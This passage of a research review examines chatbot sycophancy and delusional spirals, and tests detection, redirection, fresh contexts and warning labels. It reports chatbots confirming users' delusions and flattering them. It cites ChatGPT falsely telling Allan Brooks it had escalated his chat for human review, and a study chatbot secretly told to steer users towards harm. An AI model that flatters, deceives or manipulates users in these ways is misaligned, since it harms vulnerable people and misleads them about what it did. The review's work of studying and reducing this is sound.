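Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in these ratings between the ordinary model and the more sycophantic versions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Developers could therefore probably remove the most extreme sycophancy without losing users, but a chatbot that agreed less than today's ordinary models might lose some. Ratings from paid participants can't show how many users would switch to a rival.

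Disagreement may reduce users' trust less when it comes with evidence. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had argued against their theory, and by 0.52 points among those whose chatbot had argued for it. People found the opposing chatbot more adversarial but no more biased, and its arguments somewhat weaker.

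A warm tone may help too. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people had more moral trust, or belief in the adviser's integrity, in sycophantic replies than in non-sycophantic ones. This gap was smaller when the replies were warm and human-like, although the result was barely significant. Warmth did not change how much the replies influenced people's judgement of the conflict. A chatbot might therefore be able to tell the earthquake user kindly that the formula missed most of last year's earthquakes without making the evidence less persuasive.

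## Detecting escalation and redirecting the conversation

Most conversations don't need a rebuttal, so a chatbot could save its friction for the few that seem to be escalating. For the user with the earthquake formula, such a system would work in this order:

1. *Detect.* A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, estimates how likely it is that a false belief is growing.
2. *Decide.* The system compares the estimate with a threshold and steps in only if it is high enough.
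3. *Act.* The chatbot changes the subject or suggests outside help, for example from a seismologist or a doctor. The system could also move the conversation to a more cautious model, start a fresh context without the earlier messages, or end the chat.

The main tests of these steps score what chatbots and simulated users write, not what real people believe.

### Searching for rare cases

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In every million users, it would flag 630 who show such signs and 9,993 who don't, so 94% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI finds such signs in about 0.01% of messages, so if the detector screened single messages with the same error rates, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

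How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Sixteen false alarms for each useful one may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the next reply more careful, but not if it notifies a relative.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

A chatbot can also detect that something is wrong and still continue the conversation as before. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations, each 16 turns long, with six models. It based its 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Each user had one version with a delusion, such as believing the chatbot was a god, and one without. Both versions grew more distressed and ended by talking about self-harm, suicide or harming others.

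When the researchers asked the models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models detected it in 88% to 100% of the last four turns, depending on the model, whether or not the user had a delusion. In ordinary replies, however, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, suggested outside help at least once during the final phase in 66% of the conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figure fell from 37% to 11%.

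Stronger models did not have this problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested help more often when the user had a delusion, and fewer than 5% of their replies confirmed it. Llama-3.3-70B also suggested help more often, but 41% of its replies confirmed the delusion. The three smaller models confirmed it in 53% to 61% of their replies.

Warmth alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were associated with fewer suggestions of help when the user had a delusion (a correlation of −0.44) but slightly more when they didn't (0.26). Comforting replies were associated with fewer suggestions in both cases. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that every unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to intervene later, which would fit the real logs, where the chatbot's earlier messages influenced its later ones.

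### Eight ways of preparing a reply

The researchers then compared eight ways of preparing the model's reply, using the four open models, which had the most room to improve:

| Before replying, the model… | Confirmed delusions less? | Suggested outside help more? |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing extra (baseline) | – | – |
| Rated the user's distress | No | Yes |
| Judged whether the user had a delusion | Not significantly | Not significantly |
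| Wrote itself advice on how to reply | No | No |
| Rated distress and wrote advice | No | Yes |
| Judged delusion and wrote advice | Yes | Yes |
| Summarised the conversation | No, slightly more | No, less |
| Read a fixed safety instruction | Not significantly | Yes |

Only judging delusion and writing advice together significantly reduced confirmation of delusions. In conversations where the user had a delusion, the combination cut the odds of a higher confirmation score by 60% relative to its effect in the other conversations.

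Rating distress made almost no difference when a delusion was present, which is where it mattered most. Without a delusion, it multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36, but the presence of a delusion multiplied that figure by 2.69, giving 0.97.

The successful method relies on the model to detect whether the user has a delusion, which models often did poorly. Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the turns in which a distressed user had none, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the real ones. The models' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.33 to 0.87. The comparison between methods is also weakened because the simulated users reacted to each reply. Conversations under different methods therefore diverged, and later differences may come partly from what the users wrote.

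### Replies guided by a running score

*AI Psychosis* tested a classifier, separate from the chatbot, that gave each simulated user's message a score from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. The simulated users imitated the posts of real Reddit users, 1,166 of whom had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. In ordinary 34-turn conversations, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn with GPT-5 and two smaller models. When the researchers showed the model the score of the user's latest message before each reply, the score fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn.

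That is a large effect for such a simple addition, but the same classifier guided the replies and measured the result, so a chatbot could lower the score just by steering the simulated user towards other words. As a partial check, two people read 100 of the conversations and judged whether delusion-related language was decreasing. Their answers matched whether the intervention was used 88% of the time.

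The classifier's training also relied on which forum each post came from, so it may react to the topic as much as to the belief. Someone who describes feeling detached from their body could score highly without believing anything false. The earthquake user might score low, since a message full of magnitudes and dates reads like a technical discussion.

### Acknowledging distress without endorsing the belief

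When a chatbot redirects a conversation, its reply could follow a rule that clinicians use when treating psychosis, which Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. Clinicians acknowledge that the experience is real and distressing to the patient, avoid agreeing with the belief, and steer the conversation towards coping, safety and professional care. Psychiatrists ask what the patient believes and how it affects them, but they are cautious about questioning whether the belief is true, because a blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship.

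A chatbot that followed the rule might tell the earthquake user that it must be frightening to expect a disaster, ask how they have been sleeping, and decline to call the formula sound.

In OpenAI's blunter published example, a user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges their fear but replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then offers a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a friend or a doctor. More than 170 clinicians advised OpenAI on such replies, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when rating whether a reply was desirable.

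A safe reply can still dismiss the user's emotions. On a scale from 0 to 2 for such dismissal, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38, although human raters agreed poorly on this measure. The clinical rule also comes from work with patients. A user who merely overrates a formula may feel insulted if the chatbot suggests a psychiatrist, and an expert in the formula's subject, such as a seismologist, would help them more.

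### When chatbots suggest help

The version of the chatbot that researchers test also matters. Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by the independent researcher Sam Paech, has one model play a user in 20-turn conversations that begin with 30 different opening messages, while another grades the chatbot's replies for behaviours such as pushback, flattery and referral to help. Like most such tests, it reaches the chatbot through the API, the interface for software developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* ran 14 of these openings with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both through the API and on the ChatGPT website, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants pasted every message into the website by hand.

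ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. It also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, such as treating a delusion as true. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website than through the API. Testing a chatbot through the API can therefore make it look more or less dangerous than the website version people use.

On the website, the two models suggested help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and less often afterward, while ChatGPT-5 started low and peaked near the end. The researchers prefer the second pattern because they think help should become more prominent as a user escalates. But by turn 20 the user may already have received many affirming replies, and ChatGPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of flattery per turn. The user might be more open to doubt if the suggestion came earlier.

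A chatbot also can't tell whether anyone follows its advice. One simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital while continuing to chat. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout. In the 19 real logs, many users went through repeated crises while messaging, which led Moore and colleagues to doubt that crisis line numbers work for everyone.

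Anthropic uses a classifier on Claude's website that triggers a banner with helplines and other human support. The classifier checks for suicide and self-harm, so an escalating theory about earthquakes would not trigger the banner.

### Moving the conversation to another model

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT now moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Along with this came an update to GPT-5, for which OpenAI reported several figures on mental health conversations:

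- In real traffic, the update reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines by 65%.
- On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, 92% of replies met the guidelines, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5.
- Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

OpenAI wrote the guidelines and ran the tests. The figures describe the updated model and don't show how often the routing system catches an escalating conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out that outsiders have no way to test the router at scale, and OpenAI runs its standard safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards like the router.

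The evidence is better on whether a newer model would handle a redirected conversation well. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, then graded the models' next replies. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, appeared in 15.6% of checks on GPT-5.4, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots. The researchers had picked the excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so a fairer baseline is the 50.3% rate for GPT-4o when it answered the same messages again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%, so moving a conversation to a different model could also make it worse.

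Conversation history reduces the benefit. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

Anthropic found a similar problem when newer Claude models continued conversations begun by older ones. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time when users had talked about suicide or self-harm. In a broader set of conversations that tested for sycophancy, it corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5. Some of those conversations may not have needed correcting, since Anthropic did not select them for bad replies. A model also treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. When the same models started conversations from scratch, they scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on encouraging delusions.

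Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the safety reports published with new ones, called system cards, don't show steady progress. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from June 2026, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on its website. In September, Anthropic reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1, which did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2, which followed in November. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, including ones where the danger emerges only from the context. These categories are broad. Even OpenAI's "mental health" test, introduced in 2025, groups isolated delusions with psychosis and mania, so a good score is weak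 evidence of how a model responds to a user who slowly becomes convinced of a formula.

### Allan Brooks and the second opinion

A fresh context removes the conversation history altogether. The case of Allan Brooks suggests why that might help. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcript of more than a million words and reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in it. The spiral was therefore probably detectable, but nothing interrupted it.

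Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* in 2025 that Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Unlike the first chatbot, which had praised the idea for weeks, Gemini had no earlier replies to stay consistent with. But Gemini was also a different model, and Brooks must already have had some doubts to ask it, so the case can't show how much the fresh context contributed.

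When Brooks then tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. He wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

Asking the same chatbot for a second opinion can be harmful. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025, had asked ChatGPT to assess his mental state. It rated his risk of delusion as close to zero, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*.

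Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested fresh contexts directly. A simulated user repeatedly pressed a model to accept a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Shnaidman then tried various ways of undoing the pressure and checked whether the model's answers returned to what they would have been without it. With seven models and two sets of questions, there were 14 combinations:

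| Remedy | Combinations fully restored |
|---|---|
| Retract the claim, or tell the model to ignore it or check its answer | 2 or 3 |
| Replace the history with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Replace the history with a reconstruction of the task | 12 |
| Remove the history | 14 |

Telling the chatbot to forget everything it said about the formula may therefore achieve little unless the app deletes the text. Deleting some of it isn't enough, because the models recovered fully only after all of the pressure was removed.

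Summarising made matters slightly worse in Aquilina and colleagues' study, which seems to conflict with the success of neutral summaries. But their models received the summary in addition to the conversation, so the delusion was repeated, while Shnaidman's summary replaced the conversation and left out the user's advocacy.

Giving the models reliable evidence also worked, raising accuracy from 37% to 93% even with the whole conversation history in place. But the evidence came from the benchmark itself, and no such answer key exists for a new theory. The models were also small, and the user pushed a wrong answer for only a few turns, so the results may not hold for someone who has built a theory with a chatbot over weeks.

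An app could run this kind of check without waiting for the user to ask, by sending a neutral description of the claim to a fresh model and showing its answer beside the ongoing chat. The description would need care, because one written by the user or copied from the old chatbot's summary may repeat the chatbot's praise.

### Ending the chat

When a chatbot ends a chat, the user has to continue in a fresh context. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability for rare cases of persistently harmful or abusive conversations, mainly to protect the models' own welfare, in case they have any. Anthropic instructs Claude to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation, and not when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. Users can immediately start a new chat and still read the old one, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic Focuses on Chatbot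 Claude’s ‘Well-being’*.

The new chat would help in a delusional spiral because it begins without the chatbot's earlier praise. But a user who believes that powerful people want to suppress their formula could take the abrupt ending of the old chat as proof.

### Privacy and users who leave

Every detector has to read conversations, and one that infers a person's mental state produces something close to a medical record. *AI Psychosis* warns that others could exploit these inferences, for example to target advertising at vulnerable people, and calls for consent and clear explanations. Monitoring the chatbot's messages instead would be less intrusive. Moore and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of messages in which the chatbot expresses attachment or claims sentience, though they accept that false alarms are hard to avoid.

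Involving other people makes an intervention more intrusive. In 2025 a small team at OpenAI reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy. It later announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. Choosing the contact in advance gives users some control, but a false alarm would still lead a friend or relative to think something might be wrong.

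Users may also resent the friction. Haiku 4.5 corrected course most often among Anthropic's models because its training emphasised pushback, which Anthropic found could feel excessive. The company toned this down in Opus 4.5, which corrected course least. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people, some of whom had rejected the concerns of people around them, including family. Those interviewees might have rejected a chatbot's pushback just as easily and switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

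## Where the platform evidence fails to carry over to dialogue

The hope that friction will work on chatbots as it has on social platforms rests on three premises:

1. Friction makes people think about whether a claim is true.
2. People who think about whether a claim is true make fewer mistakes about it.
3. Both of these effects also occur in conversations with chatbots.

Together they imply that friction would reduce belief escalation. But each premise holds only under certain conditions, and delusional spirals meet few of them.

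### Whether friction makes chatbot users think about truth

On social media, interruptions that prompted people to think about accuracy made them more discerning. A delay alone in a chatbot doesn't prompt users to do this, and they may take the wait as a sign that the model is thinking hard.

A message about accuracy is more likely to work. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each reply from ChatGPT or Claude and puts a small label under any reply with a problem, such as overconfidence or flattery. For the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them to the 45 participants. For the second, it displayed the labels.

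Afterward, 44 of the 45 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. But in their next message, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after only 8.7% of flagged replies when the labels were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not significant. They also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the week with labels.

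Some participants seem to have relied on the tool instead of checking replies themselves. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", so a warning on one reply can raise trust in the others. If the detector missed some of the praise for an earthquake formula, the user might take the lack of a label as approval. The study had no control group. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the labels, so ordinary users would probably give them less attention.

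### Whether thinking about truth reduces error

Judging truth early protected people from repeated falsehoods only when they already knew the relevant fact. An experiment on chatbot answers fits that pattern. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Six answers were correct, six had subtle errors and six had glaring ones. Half the participants saw a notice with each answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

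The notice made the false answers seem slightly less accurate without significantly affecting how accurate the true ones seemed. This effect on belief is the kind of improvement that accuracy prompts aim for. However, participants could reject many of the false answers using general knowledge. One answer changed "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and described this as a secret of the world's space agencies. Participants also read fixed answers and couldn't ask the chatbot to defend them.

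People who bring their own mistaken theory to a chatbot may be harder to help. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots. When the less sycophantic chatbot directly corrected one participant's wrong explanation for a fault, the participant ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. The participant was thinking about whether the claim was true, but used the mistaken theory to judge the chatbot instead of checking the theory against the evidence.

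Knowledge of chatbots may help more than general vigilance. When a chatbot's answers were wrong, participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) who knew more about chatbots were more accurate, and those who trusted chatbots more were less accurate. These correlations don't show that teaching people about chatbots would make them more accurate.

### From a public feed to a private conversation

Even when friction makes people think and thinking helps, differences between a feed and a chat affect the result. Most platform studies measured sharing, but belief escalation is a change in belief, which considerably weakens the case for friction in chatbots. The case isn't reversed, because the notice in Nahar and colleagues' experiment lowered belief in false answers, though it had no significant effect on how often people chose to share them.

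An accuracy prompt reminds distracted people to think about accuracy, which they already care about. But a user who has spent forty turns asking whether their formula works is already thinking about accuracy, so under the limited-attention model of sharing, the prompt adds nothing.

A prompt meant to create friction could backfire if it sends an absorbed user back to a sycophantic chatbot for confirmation, because the chatbot may reinforce the false belief. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, across seven model families. Newer models may agree less often.

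The headlines used in experiments are fixed, and fact-checkers have already judged them. Readers therefore have some chance of knowing whether a headline is true, and researchers can measure how well they tell true headlines from false ones. Nobody has judged a chatbot user's own formula for predicting earthquakes, and the user can adjust it every time it misses one. This weakens the case for using accuracy reminders in dialogue, because a reminder doesn't give the user anything to check the formula against.

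People may also find a claim more persuasive when they help write it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased text. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and moved more than those of people who saw the suggestions as static text.

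On a platform, friction can also protect people who never see it. If everyone forwards a rumour 10% less, the reduction compounds with each round of forwarding. In the earlier odds example, making 10% of the chatbot's twenty replies neutral would lower the user's final confidence only from about 95% to 93%. A neutral reply may make later praise less likely, but only within the same conversation.

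A crowd also contains people who disagree. Cheng and colleagues gave AI models posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average. Someone who takes a dispute or a theory to a chatbot instead of a forum loses that source of friction, which also weakens the case for applying platform evidence to chatbots.

Differences between users weaken the argument less. On Facebook, prompts had a significant effect only on people who had recently shared misinformation, which suggests that an intervention can fail to help most users and still help those at risk. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery influences the general population, so experiments on ordinary users are relevant to vulnerable ones. The argument therefore holds for ordinary users with weakly held beliefs, but it is untested for people who are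 manic, sleepless or already convinced, because researchers have tested warnings mainly on paid volunteers.

### Warnings beside a chatbot that agrees

A platform's accuracy prompt usually appears beside a static post, but a warning in a chatbot has to counteract the chatbot's praise. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether it can. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

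The table shows the effect of each banner in standard deviations, compared with no banner:

| Outcome | AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
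| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI notice had no significant effect on any measured outcome. Both sycophancy warnings significantly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the likelihood of returning, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or whether they would try to repair the relationship.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity and people's belief that they were right by similar amounts, 0.11 and 0.09 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for the change in belief runs from −0.20 to +0.02, so the warning may have helped slightly. But even −0.20 would be a small effect for a warning that stayed on screen throughout the conversation and described exactly what the chatbot was doing.

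Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and validated by the chatbot, and the warnings did not reduce those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it flatters them. The ideal reasoners in Chandra and colleagues' simulations benefited much more from a warning, but they could estimate the chatbot's sycophancy from its replies and had no feelings that flattery could affect.

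Warnings also failed with the biased writing assistant, whether people received them before or after writing. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most users considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced them. A general warning about a tool's bias does little for people who think their own conversation with it was fair.

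Labelling text as AI-written made it less persuasive in some studies but not in others. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference among people who thought an AI had written them, people who thought a human expert had, and people who saw no label. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes some studies in which AI labels did weaken a message, including one where people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things, since people can rate an argument as weak and still change their view because of it.

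A disclaimer can even make a chatbot seem more honest. One respondent in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence. The survey was exploratory and covered 52 mostly well-educated people, so it shows only that some users may react this way. If many do, a disclaimer from a chatbot that is affirming a false belief would do harm by making users trust it more. Larger experiments have found that general warnings do little, which weakens the case for using them but doesn't show that they do harm.

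### Warnings about particular sentences

More specific warnings have worked much better in one experiment. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After the third reply, half of them saw a compulsory notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, they saw a tag under each manipulative reply with the type of pressure it used. They could click the tag to highlight the manipulative phrase, learn how the tactic worked and see what hidden goal it might serve.

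People who saw no disclosures in the chat moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those who saw them moved 3.3 points. This 78% reduction shows that such warnings can affect belief, at least immediately afterward.

Participants who saw the disclosures often pushed back but rarely accused the chatbot of manipulating them. They argued with the substance of its advice in 28.4% of their messages and tried to redirect it, for example by asking for other options, in 24.0%. They questioned its motives in only 4.6%. In 40.5% of messages they didn't resist at all, and people who sent more of these tended to move further towards the chatbot's position. People who were harder to persuade may have argued more, so this doesn't show that arguing protected anyone. *Safety Nudges* also recorded what people wrote next, but it didn't test whether they believed the flagged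 claims.

These disclosures may have done better than Ibrahim and colleagues' banners because they pointed to particular phrases, explained the tactic and revealed that the chatbot had its own agenda. Smith and colleagues tested all these features together, so they can't tell which mattered. Participants may also have reported less change because they didn't want to admit being influenced by a chatbot they knew was manipulative.

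The chatbot's aim is probably the most important difference for belief escalation. Smith and colleagues' chatbot pushed participants towards a view most of them didn't hold, on topics chosen because they were unsure about them. Learning that someone is trying to manipulate you gives you a reason to keep your original opinion. In a delusional spiral, the user's original opinion is the false belief, and the chatbot is agreeing with it. To act on a "flattery" tag, the user has to give up praise they enjoy. Participants in *Safety Nudges* rated 80% of labels about overconfidence as helpful, but only 58% of those about flattery and 42% of those about the chatbot presenting itself as human-like.

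The disclosures also relied on information an ordinary app wouldn't have. The chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and the tags displayed that choice. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels barely matched their own (κ of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the two researchers agreed only moderately with each other. Flattery may be easier to recognise than a hidden agenda, but any system that highlights it would face the same kind of disagreement over what to label.

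### Whether people stop noticing repeated warnings

Platforms show accuracy prompts occasionally, but a delusional spiral can run to hundreds of turns. In the 19 logs, conversations averaged about 82 messages, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. A perfect detector that labelled every sycophantic message might show nearly 30 warnings in an average conversation.

People often stop responding to warnings they see all the time, an effect psychologists call habituation. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports that most quantitative studies of security and privacy notices have found that users dismiss the notices more often than they should. Some of those studies attribute this to habituation, and others find that users misunderstood the warning.

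The evidence from chatbots is much thinner. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed reminder to verify a chatbot's advice and cautions that its effect may not last in long-term use. Todkar interprets low ratings for banners at the top of AI-related text as a sign that people ignore them. But participants rated the banners' influence at 3.11 out of 5, and the rating was 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings are not a reliable measure of attention.

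*Safety Nudges* comes closest to everyday use, but its labels were visible for only a week. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 participants reported verifying replies more than before. Some of the caution may outlast the warnings, though people tend to overstate good habits. One participant admitted, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." Smith and colleagues measured a single session. Neither study shows whether a warning still affects belief after a month of daily use, so we don't know how much repetition weakens the case for warnings.

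Better design might slow habituation. The extension in *Safety Nudges* flagged 1,537 replies in the second week, but grouping repeats of the same concern within a few turns reduced these to 1,094 distinct episodes. Varying the wording could help too. According to *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), clicks on marketing notifications built from fixed templates typically fall by 15% to 25% over 30 days, and by less when a language model varies the message. But this evidence concerns clicks on offers and may not apply to whether users heed warnings.

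Interviews that Smith and colleagues held before their experiment suggest a limit to how much a warning can explain. The 12 interviewees found a permanent panel of detected tactics overwhelming and rarely used it, but they did read short tags beneath the replies. The final version therefore interrupted people once and let them open further details.

MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views. The chatbot's praise may therefore grow stronger while the user pays less attention to its repeated warnings.

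### What may still carry over

A short notice is easy to add, can reach every user and barely interrupts anyone, so even a small average effect could make it worthwhile, as may be the case for accuracy prompts on Facebook. The sycophancy warnings in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also made people slightly less likely to return to a flattering chatbot, which could reduce their exposure to it even if the warnings didn't change their minds.

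Casual users whose belief is still weak have the most to gain. They resemble the participants in two experiments: Nahar and colleagues', who had no stake in the answers, and Smith and colleagues', who were unsure to begin with. Someone who has just thought of an earthquake formula, and gives it a 10% chance of working, might respond to a note that the chatbot hasn't checked the formula against earthquake records. The note tells the user what to look up, unlike a general notice that AI can make mistakes.
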